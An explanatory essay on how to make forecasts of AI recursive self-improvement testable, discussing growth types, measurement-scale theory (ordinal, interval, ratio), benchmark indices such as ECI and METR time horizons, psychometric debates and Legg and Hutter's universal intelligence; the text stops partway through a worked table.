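# Measuring the growth of machine intelligence, and making forecasts of recursive self-improvement testable

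## What a forecast of recursive self-improvement claims

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Some people forecast that this will speed up AI progress sharply within a few years, perhaps without limit. Others expect AI to remain a very useful tool for its developers, with progress continuing at roughly its present pace or slowing down. Which group is right affects how long governments, companies and safety researchers have to prepare. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because people use the term for different things and rarely name a measurement that would prove them wrong.

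Some relevant measurements exist. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimates each model's task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. AI companies publish figures on how much of their own code AI writes. Whether any of these numbers counts for or against a forecast depends on what the forecaster claimed, and the founding statement of the idea contained very little that a measurement could test.

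### Good's argument and its missing quantities

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

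Good's premises do not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although he wrote "unquestionably". They hold in both of the following cases, and neither is an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some test of intelligence. It designs a machine that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175, which designs one that scores 187.5, each gain being half the last. Every machine builds a better one, forever, but none reaches 200. Or suppose the gains stay the same size but each generation takes twice as long to build as the one before, so progress would keep slowing.

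To rule out such cases, Good would have needed a scale for intelligence, the size of the gain from one machine to the next, the time and resources each step takes, and some account of whether the steps get harder. He did guess at how steeply intelligence rises with spending. He thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. But nobody can check that guess without a scale for intelligence.

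Good's paper concludes that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not, but a miss counts only slightly against a forecast with odds a little above even. It also didn't test Good's claim about an intelligence explosion, because that claim was conditional on the machine being built and included no rate.

Later writers tried to supply the rate. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Even that may not be enough, because a machine that is 10% more intelligent and 10% better at design will improve more slowly if the next 10% is 20% harder to find. In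 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking power results from using thinking power to make better minds. That amount could turn out to be too small to support Good's conclusion.

### Current uses of the term

Cunningham, an economist at METR, collected definitions from 28 publications, dating from Good's paper to June 2026. Most of the terms in the collection are used by only one author each. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that many authors use, but they define it differently. In a research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham find that authors agree only that the term refers to feedback in which models' capabilities affect how models improve.

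In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement includes any such feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the subject, deliberately uses the term this broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Its examples of AI assisting AI research include a better optimisation method for training neural networks (2016) and a faster way to multiply matrices (2022). Recursive self-improvement in this sense began years ago, so a forecast that it will occur cannot turn out to be wrong.

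The term also has a narrower use, for a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls this "prosaic" recursive self-improvement, one of two versions he distinguishes in *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026), and believes it has started at Anthropic. The main evidence is that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Marina Favaro and Clark, who published the figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, say it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. In a poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent put the gain in output at about four times, and Favaro and Clark suspect the true gain was somewhat lower.

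Something has clearly sped up, but compounding is a stronger claim. A laboratory that becomes four times as productive and stays there has made a one-time gain. The gain compounds only if the extra productivity leads to models that raise productivity again, and by enough to matter compared with the extra chips and staff the company was adding anyway. A count of merged code cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of more chips and staff.

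Favaro and Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. They say that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Clark calls it the "maximalist" version and gives it a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. The definition requires the AI to do the work unaided but sets no speed, so an AI could meet it even if it took longer to build its successor than a team of people would have.

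Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, treats speed as the defining feature of recursive self-improvement. *Lossy self-improvement* sets three conditions: the loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models; each round must bring a bigger improvement than the last; and the loop must not lose efficiency to friction as it runs. Together, these conditions amount to faster-than-exponential growth. Lambert expects friction to prevent this, because automated research works best on single, narrow targets, adding more agents brings more repetition, and people will still decide who gets computing power. He expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. Lambert agrees with Clark that models already take part in their own development, but the two disagree about the shape of the curve, which is easy to miss because both use the term "recursive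 self-improvement".

Machine-learning researchers also use the term in a stricter sense. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes to the agent. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver itself to get better, so a fixed training recipe does not qualify even if it produces a stronger agent every month. To test whether the improver has got better, a researcher would have to give the old and new versions the same starting agent and compare how much each improves it.

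### Four claims that come apart

Because of this confusion, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) avoids using the term in a technical sense and defines four separate notions instead.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs. Most technologies have such loops, and even strong ones can operate without producing dramatic change. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and human review of that code had become a new bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic cites, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If writing code takes half of a project's time, even cutting that time to zero would only make the project twice as fast.

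*Automatability* of research and development means that AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might still employ the humans because of regulation or slow adoption. Progress might slow down even after research is fully automated, although this is roughly the point at which Good thought the intelligence explosion would follow. For example, suppose AI does all the research on algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. If ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, then a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by a second that takes 18 and a third that takes 27.

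*Self-sustaining acceleration* occurs when AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. It can stop well short of an explosion. For example, suppose training a model has two necessary parts, one that uses 90 units of compute and one that uses 10, and AI is good at improving only the larger part. Growth in overall efficiency may accelerate for a while, but efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, because the smaller part still needs its 10 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely because AI is better at some tasks than others.

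An *intelligence explosion*, in their vocabulary, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

These notions do not each depend on the one before. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds human staff constant rather than removing them, so progress could accelerate while people still do part of the research. Nobody has been able to observe the situation it describes, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at the leading laboratories has been growing two- to threefold a year. One can only infer what would have happened with both held fixed, using a model of how research responds to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the feedback is now weaker than self-sustaining acceleration requires, but getting stronger.

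### Linear, exponential and faster

The four notions use a few terms for growth. A quantity grows *linearly* if it gains the same amount in every period, and *exponentially* if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. It grows *super-exponentially* if that factor keeps rising.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, 4, 5 |
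|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |

The columns differ in how their doubling times change. In the linear column the doubling time lengthens, from one year (1 to 2) to two years (2 to 4) to four years (4 to 8). In the exponential column it is always 12 months. In the last column it falls from 12 months in the first year to about 7.6 in the second, 6 in the third and 5.2 in the fourth. For a quantity that multiplies by F every year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln F. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles about every 7.6 months. When economists say that growth "fizzles", they mean that the growth rate falls, though the quantity may keep rising forever, as in the linear column.

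Growth is super-exponential only if the doubling time keeps falling. Anthropic reports that METR's task time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four, which raises yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to about 8. A single drop like this is also consistent with one exponential followed by a faster one, so it does not establish super-exponential growth.

Super-exponential growth comes in two kinds. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before: 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. These times add up to 24 months, so the quantity passes every finite level within two years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Now suppose the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on, giving 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The doubling time again shrinks towards zero, but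 the sum of these times grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham also quotes, call growth that stays finite on every date a "Type I" explosion and growth that reaches a singularity "Type II".

The two series are very hard to tell apart early on. Both complete their second doubling in month 18. One completes its third in month 21 and the other in month 22, a gap far too small to show up in a noisy index.

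A forecast of the singular kind of intelligence explosion, in which a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, is certain to fail if taken literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity; the usual view is that the equations stop fitting at some point before that date. A serious forecaster therefore has to say how far and how fast the quantity will rise while the equations still fit.

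### The parts of a testable forecast

Consider the sentence "AI has begun to improve itself, and progress will soon take off." No observation could refute it. Here is a version that could turn out false, with numbers chosen only to illustrate the form:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, the highest ECI score reached by a model from OpenAI or Anthropic will rise at least twice as many points per year as it did between 1 January 2024 and 31 December 2026. The forecast will be judged on Epoch AI's data as of 31 March 2029. It is void if training compute or research staff at the two companies grew faster in the later period than in the earlier one, or if Epoch AI has no estimate for them.

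The *quantity* is now a published score, whereas "progress" might have meant revenue, lines of code or algorithmic efficiency. The choice matters because several recent models of recursive self-improvement describe AI that keeps getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

A forecast also needs a *scale*. "Twice as many points" is meaningful only if a point near the top of the index represents as much as a point lower down. Whether steady gains in points count as linear or exponential growth depends on a convention. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so a steady yearly gain in points, which is linear growth in the raw score, counts as exponential growth in capability.

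The *growth model* is the crudest part of the sample forecast. It compares two straight lines, so the forecast would come true whether the pace jumped once or kept increasing. A forecaster who expects the pace to keep increasing should also predict that the gain in 2028 will exceed the gain in 2027.

A *baseline* is the earlier rate used to measure a speedup. It can easily shift, as it does in accounts of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Favaro and Clark measure the increase from 2021–2025 in one place and from 2024 alone in another. In his newsletter, Clark compares 2026 with 2021–2024 and refers to all the code merged, not code per engineer. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and climbed during 2025, so these comparisons cannot all give the same multiple.

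The condition on compute and staff is a proxy for the claim that AI's own research causes the faster rise. Without it, a company could make the forecast come true by buying more chips. It is also the condition most likely to void the forecast, because outside estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released after 2024. Even if the condition holds, the faster rise might have another cause, such as a lucky discovery by a person.

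The *forecast period* replaces "soon" with an end date, so that the forecast can turn out to be false. The last part is the *resolution rule*, which fixes in advance who will judge the outcome and on what evidence. Clark's maximalist forecast has a period and a probability but no such rule, and its wording has varied. Cunningham and colleagues quote it, from May 2026, as a forecast of a system "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". In the same week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported it as a forecast of a model "fully training its successor". If at the end of 2028 a laboratory has a model that could build its successor autonomously, but has kept people in charge of that work, the forecast is true under the first wording and false under the second.

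## Checking that a growth rate on the scale means something

The machines in the earlier chain score 100, 150, 175 and 187.5 on some test of intelligence, each gain half the last. No machine in the chain ever reaches 200, so progress seems to be slowing to a stop. If we instead score each machine as 100 divided by the distance between its old score and 200, the scores become 1, 2, 4 and 8. The machines and their order are unchanged, but measured intelligence now doubles with every generation and has no upper limit.

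So the chain fizzles on one scale and grows exponentially on the other. Anyone who forecasts exponential growth in a capability index, a single number meant to measure how capable an agent is across many tasks, needs a reason to prefer one scale. Otherwise, the forecast depends partly on how somebody chose to express the scores.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual way of classifying scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and its 19 members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. Stevens thought they disagreed mainly about what "measurement" means. He proposed classifying each scale by the ways its numbers can be changed without making the scale a worse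 measure.

On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the scores carries meaning, so any increasing transformation, one that keeps higher scores above lower ones, is allowed. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where squaring every number would lose no information because the order would stay the same.

On an *interval* scale, differences are also meaningful. The scale can be converted to another by replacing each value x with ax + b, where a is positive, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios of values can change in the conversion. When a day warms from 10 to 20 °C, its Celsius reading doubles, but its Fahrenheit reading rises by only 36%, from 50 to 68, so the day has not become twice as hot. Ratios of differences stay the same. Warming from 20 to 40 °C is twice as large a change as warming from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two changes are 36 and 18 degrees.

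On a *ratio* scale the zero is fixed too, so the only change allowed is multiplying every value by the same positive number. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. In kelvins, the day warmed from 283 to 293, or by 3.5%, and this percentage is the same on any ratio scale of temperature. Length, duration and money are also measured on ratio scales.

Anyone who assigns a type of scale to a variable makes an empirical assumption about it (Narens, 1981). Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the classification to AI. A model's place on a leaderboard is ordinal, while training time, energy use and parameter count have ratio scales. His example of an interval scale, which he calls hypothetical, is a capability score from item response theory, a statistical model that infers test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty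 together from the scores.

### Why "exponential" needs a ratio scale

Exponential growth means growth by a constant factor in each equal period, so the term is fully meaningful only on a scale where ratios are meaningful. Suppose an index I takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. Its base-2 logarithm takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. Raising 2 to the power I gives 2, 4, 16 and 256, which is doubly exponential growth. In general, if I(t) = I₀e^(gt), then log I is a straight line with slope g, and exp I is the exponential of an exponential. All three versions rank the agents identically, so if the scale is only ordinal, there is no basis for choosing one as the true shape of growth.

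Scoring each agent by the date on which the best model first reached its level turns any rising curve into a straight line. The shape of a single trend therefore means nothing until something other than the ranking fixes the scale.

Even shifting every score by the same amount changes the growth rate. An index that rises from 130 to 150 in a year has grown by 15%. If 100 is subtracted from every score, the same rise is from 30 to 50, which is growth of 67%. The index would double in 4.8 years at the first rate and in 1.4 years at the second. If the scale's zero point is arbitrary, neither rate is more correct.

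A shift can also change the kind of growth. Adding 100 to the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives 101, 102, 104 and 108. The yearly growth rates are then 1%, 2% and 3.8%, and a rising growth rate means super-exponential growth. Subtracting 0.9 instead makes the values multiply by 11, then 2.8, then 2.3, so growth appears to slow down.

Adding a constant to an index changes its percentage growth but not its yearly gains. If the index goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years, it gains 1, 2 and 4 points, and those gains double each year whatever the constant. A forecaster who has good reason to trust an index's intervals but not its zero point can therefore predict that each year's gain will be twice the last, rather than predict a percentage.

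### What survives a change of scale

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's view that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate version of a scale replaces another. Forecasts should meet the same standard, because otherwise two honest judges using different versions of the scale could reach opposite verdicts. How fully a forecast meets it depends on what the forecast claims.

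| Claim | Ratio scale | Interval scale | Ordinal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score doubles every year | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Each year's gain is twice the last | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Progress is twice as fast as in the baseline period | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| A model reaches a fixed level by a certain date | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| AI help cuts the time needed to reach a fixed level to a third | Survives | Survives | Survives |
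| The score goes to infinity on a certain date | Survives | Survives | Survives some transformations |

The claim about the baseline period concerns a *slope ratio*, the rate of progress on an index in one period divided by the rate in a baseline period. If the best score rises from 100 to 110 in a two-year baseline period and from 110 to 130 in the next two years, the slopes are 5 and 10 points a year, so the slope ratio is 2. The ratio is still 2 if every score x is replaced by ax + b, because b cancels when we subtract scores and a cancels when we divide the slopes.

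Other increasing transformations change it:

| New score for x | Scores at the start, after 2 years and after 4 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100, 110, 130 | 2 |
| 2 to the power (x − 100)/10 | 1, 2, 8 | 6 |
| log₂ of (x − 90)/10 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| −100/(x − 90) | −10, −5, −2.5 | 0.5 |

Depending on the transformation, progress has sped up sixfold, doubled its pace, held steady or slowed to half its earlier pace, even though the models stay in the same order. Other transformations that keep this order can make the ratio of the new pace to the old any positive number. A forecast that the ECI will rise twice as many points per year as before is therefore only as good as the case for treating ECI points as equal units.

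The date on which a model reaches a fixed level is a much safer measure than a growth rate. If f is an increasing transformation, a score x is at least L exactly when f(x) is at least f(L), so the best model reaches the level on the same day on every such scale. The judge must convert the level along with the scores. This is easiest if the level is defined by a task or a particular agent's performance, rather than by a number that the index's publisher may later rescale.

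Transforming the scale doesn't change the dates, so it doesn't change the durations between them either. Suppose a laboratory with AI help takes 8 months to get from the level of one named model to the level of another, and would have taken 24 months without it. The speedup is threefold on every scale, because the index only marks the start and the finish, and the time between them is measured in months. (Nobody observes the 24 months, so someone has to estimate them.) A ratio of slopes is also the same on every scale if both periods cover the same stretch, from A to B, because the slopes are (B − A)/24 and (B − A)/8, and B − A cancels. But a baseline period normally covers lower levels than the period after it, so the two stretches don't cancel and the ratio depends on the scale.

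A finite-time singularity survives a transformation of the scores only if the transformation is unbounded, meaning that it rises past every limit as the score does. For example, the score x = 1/(2 − t), with t in years, goes to infinity at two years. It is 1 after one year, 10 after 1.9 years and 100 after 1.99 years. The base-10 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the logarithm also goes to infinity at two years, though much more slowly. But replacing x with x/(1 + x), which is always below 1, turns the curve into 1/(3 − t), which approaches 1 as the two years run out. A percentage score on a benchmark is also bounded, so a singularity there would look like a model getting close to 100%.

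A transformation can also show growth to infinity where there is none. If a model's benchmark score rises steadily from 90% to 100%, its odds of answering correctly rise from 9 to infinity in a finite time, although the benchmark has only run out of questions the model gets wrong. The transformation must therefore also give a finite number to every score an agent can reach. Even when both conditions are met, the result is of limited use to a forecaster, because real quantities stop short of infinity and any finite stretch of the curve becomes a straight line on some scale.

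### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability are in the same position or a worse one. The essay begins with two graphs of recent progress, which looks fairly steady on the ECI and accelerating on METR's task time horizon. Lewis considers them essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis, and thinks neither axis measures capability.

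Percentage growth in the ECI itself is indefensible. Lewis notes that Epoch AI first scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, because it changed how it sets the scale. Whether intervals on the scale are meaningful is a harder question. Lewis answers that a claim about capability has to connect the measurement to the thing measured, and the thing measured to what people care about.

Both hops succeed for sprinting, because a stopwatch measures running speed on a ratio scale and speed is what we want to know. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. For footballers, the stopwatch still measures running speed, but the second hop fails because being a good footballer is not proportional to running speed. For ball control, even the first hop fails, because points on a test of ball skills need not represent equal differences in skill.

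Claims about order can hold even when the connections are fairly loose. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But we could say the first is "50% better" only if both connections were almost exact.

Lizka Vaintrob's earlier essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* shows how this affects a benchmark. FrontierMath has 300 difficult mathematics problems, so a model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more. The gain would be the same whether a new training method had made the model better at mathematics in general or the model had picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to need. Vaintrob recommends using such benchmarks for rough rankings and for tracking milestones, which remain valid under every increasing transformation of the score.

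Rankings can fail as well. Vaintrob describes models that solve fewer of FrontierMath's easier problems than another model but more of its hardest ones. Perrier concludes more generally that a single scale of capability may not exist if one system is better at some tasks and worse at others. Changing the scale doesn't affect a date forecast, but this problem does, which is another reason to define the level by particular tasks.

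One of Lewis's arguments is weaker than it looks. Lewis says that if capability were proportional to the task time horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before. But any quantity that more than doubles in one step grows more in that step than in all its earlier growth. This is true of computing power, and nobody concludes that computing power lacks a proper scale. The result seems absurd only to someone who already has a sense of how large the steps in capability are, which is itself a judgement about intervals.

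### Michell's objection to mental testing

Psychologists had this dispute about human abilities long before anyone tested a language model. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) argues that psychometrics, the field that designs and analyses mental tests, depends on abilities being quantities, a hypothesis its practitioners have never seriously tested.

An attribute can have ordered levels without being a quantity. For a quantity, the levels must also add up. Whenever one level is greater than another, there must be a third that makes up exactly the difference, and the order of addition must not change the sum. Anyone can check that lengths meet these conditions by laying rods end to end. Michell finds no psychological theory that could explain what would make one test question require exactly twice as much ability as another. Theories of thinking sometimes explain why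 one question is harder than another, but that only puts the questions in order.

Michell thinks that testers' routine shifting and stretching of test scores cannot show that ability has equal units, and that only the structure of ability itself could make those transformations the right ones. Many psychologists had reasoned in the opposite direction, concluding from the testers' practice that the scores form an interval scale.

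The best defence of equal units comes from item response theory. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β)),

where θ is the person's ability and β the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. One unit above the question's difficulty it is 73%, and two units above it is 88%. Success rates seem to reveal distances as well as order.

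Michell replies that the distances come entirely from error. If testers could remove every distraction, slip and lucky guess, people would get every question up to their level right and every harder one wrong. Someone one unit above a question and someone two units above it would both have a 100% chance of answering it correctly, so only the order would be left. Better observation normally makes a measurement more precise, but here it would destroy the measurement. Michell compares this to a planetary system that is visible only through a haze and vanishes when the haze clears.

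This objection seems weaker for AI than for people. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a tester can ask the same model the same question a thousand times without the model keeping any memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. A success rate of 73% is then an observable fact about the model and need not come from a badly controlled test. If developers switch the randomness off, though, Michell's argument applies again.

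Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had answered an earlier version of the charge. Researchers routinely test item response models against data, and regularly reject them. They never test the assumption of quantity by itself, only together with others, such as the assumption that only one ability is at work and that success follows a particular curve. But scientists always test several hypotheses at once, so Borsboom and Mellenbergh see nothing pathological in that. Michell counters that test designers usually throw out the questions that fit the model badly, so a good fit reflects their choice of questions and is very little evidence about ability.

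Michell also proposes a sharper test. When a stronger agent attempts an easier task, order alone predicts that it will do better. Distances matter only when one compares a stronger agent on a harder task with a weaker agent on an easier one. These comparisons have to fit together if ability has equal units. For example, suppose success depends on the sum of an agent's ability and a task's easiness, and two things are true:

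- Model A does better on task 2 than model B does on task 1.
- Model B does better on task 3 than model C does on task 2.

Then A must do better on task 3 than C does on task 1. This follows because the terms for model B and task 2 cancel when each line is written as an inequality between two sums and the inequalities are added. Clear violations would be evidence against an additive scale. An evaluator could run this test on AI models, as long as the tasks were not chosen because they pass it.

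Passing would support an interval scale, but it would not settle whether progress is exponential. In Michell's algebra, substituting S = e^θ and D = e^β turns the Rasch formula into P = S/(S + D). The predictions stay the same, but ability now enters as a ratio, S/D, instead of a difference, θ − β. An agent that gains one unit of θ every year therefore progresses linearly in θ and exponentially in S, and no test result could show which of the two is its real ability.

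### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

The formula S/(S + D) is also the Bradley–Terry model of contests. Each player has a strength s, and player i beats player j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ), so the odds are sᵢ to sⱼ. Multiplying every strength by the same positive number is the only change that preserves all the odds. If two players have strengths 2 and 1, adding ten to both changes the odds from 2 to 1 to 12 to 11, while squaring both changes them to 4 to 1. A player with zero strength loses to everyone. Lewis accepts that this is a true ratio scale, on which a player who doubles in strength doubles their odds against every opponent.

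Elo ratings, which chess players use, are logarithms of these strengths. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and doubling one's strength adds about 120 points. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400; under the model, the stronger player's odds are more than 3,000 to 1. A chess program that gains 120 points every year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength, in the precise sense that its odds against any fixed opponent double every year.

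They are still only odds of winning a particular kind of contest. If one player beats another in 60% of games, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the same two play matches of 11 games without draws, the better player wins about 75% of the matches, at odds of about 3 to 1. Neither player has changed, but on the scale the better one is now three times as strong as the other instead of one and a half times. Lewis gives the more extreme case of the best chess programs, which never lose to a human. On this scale that would make them infinitely better, although they never lose mainly because they don't make clear mistakes.

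Evaluators can turn a benchmark into a contest by counting each correct answer as a win against the question. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so the first model has twice the strength. In Lewis's terms, this completes the first hop but not the second. A model that does better than another on 99.9% of coding problems has odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it, but is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

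### Choosing the scale that makes the laws simplest

Physicists did not settle what temperature is by using thermometers alone. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands by exactly the same amount for every degree, and the two deviate in different ways, so intervals that are equal on a mercury thermometer can be unequal on an alcohol one. Physicists eventually adopted a scale on which the laws of heat take a simple form. Lewis allows that some theory may one day provide such a scale for intelligence.

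Some people think the logarithm of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) is already a suitable scale. As effective compute grows, a model's success rate on a given kind of task tends to follow an S-shaped curve. The curve is roughly symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and its width is broadly similar for many different tests. It is lopsided when plotted against effective compute itself, and much wider for harder tests. Proponents argue that the logarithm is the natural scale because it makes so many curves look alike.

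Human exams offer some support. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times as much effective compute moves a model up by about one standard deviation of human performance. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The estimate has wide error bars, and it assumes that standard deviations are equal steps in ability.

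If this defence works, the growth can no longer be called exponential, because a tenfold increase in effective compute every year would add one standard deviation a year, which is linear growth.

But a rival law is just as simple. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of test loss, a measure of how inaccurate a model's predictions are. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of training compute, so ten times the compute makes a model 12% more accurate, and doubling its accuracy takes about a million times the compute. On this scale, exponential growth in compute does produce exponential growth in accuracy, but at a much lower rate. If compute grew tenfold every year, accuracy would double about every six years.

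The two scales are related in the same way as θ and S in the Rasch model. The logarithm of accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The symmetry of the S-curves doesn't settle which scale to use either, because a curve that is symmetrical against log C also has a simple formula in C, Cᵏ/(Cᵏ + Dᵏ), where D is the compute at which the model succeeds half the time and k sets the steepness. Simplicity can rule out scales on which every task follows a different law, but it can't settle the choice between a scale and its logarithm, and whether growth is exponential depends on that choice.

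Choosing the zero is a problem here too. No model can predict text perfectly, so some of the loss is permanent, and accuracy has a ceiling if we measure it as the reciprocal of the whole loss. Subtracting the permanent part first removes that ceiling.

### Tying the scale to consequences

The other way to make growth rates meaningful is to stop measuring capability in general and count something that already has a true zero, such as hours saved, money earned or compute needed. Vaintrob is more comfortable with measures of this kind, including the task time horizon and studies of how much faster people work with AI help. Exponential growth is well defined for such a quantity, and a forecast about that quantity alone requires no further inference about general capability.

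The answer then depends on which consequence we count. Suppose a model's error rate halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. A company that sells single answers gets 90, then 95, then 97.5 good answers per hundred, so the number of good answers grows more slowly each year. Another company needs long chains of steps in which every step is right. If errors are independent, the longest chain the model completes at least half the time doubles every year, from about 6.6 steps to 13.5 to 27. Both companies are correctly measuring the same model on ratio scales.

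A gain in intelligence matters for recursive self-improvement through its effect on AI research. Chalmers's proportionality thesis needs a ratio scale both for intelligence and for the capacity to design it. On an index with an arbitrary zero, "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning. For a model that scores 130, a 10% gain is 13 points, but it is 3 points if we first subtract 100 from every score.

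A forecaster can avoid the problem by comparing how long successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take. Time and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability both have a true zero. The capability index is then needed only to identify models at that level, and an ordinal scale is enough for that. But efficiency may improve faster at one level than at another, so the forecaster has to state which level the forecast is for.

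## Measuring agents of any kind on one scale

Naming particular tasks is a good way to specify a level of capability for language models, but it is less useful for comparing a language model with a chess program, a bat or a person. Forecasts of recursive self-improvement often depend on such comparisons. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass every human, and its successors might be unlike any system that exists today. Several researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence for any kind of agent.

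### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the *agent*, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. Its inner workings don't matter.
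- μ is an *environment*, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
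- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want agents that assume simple patterns to score well on average.

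This toy calculation uses three environments and invented numbers to compare a generalist that learns a little about everything with a chess program that plays perfect chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between two actions | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Bet on biased coins | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Play chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

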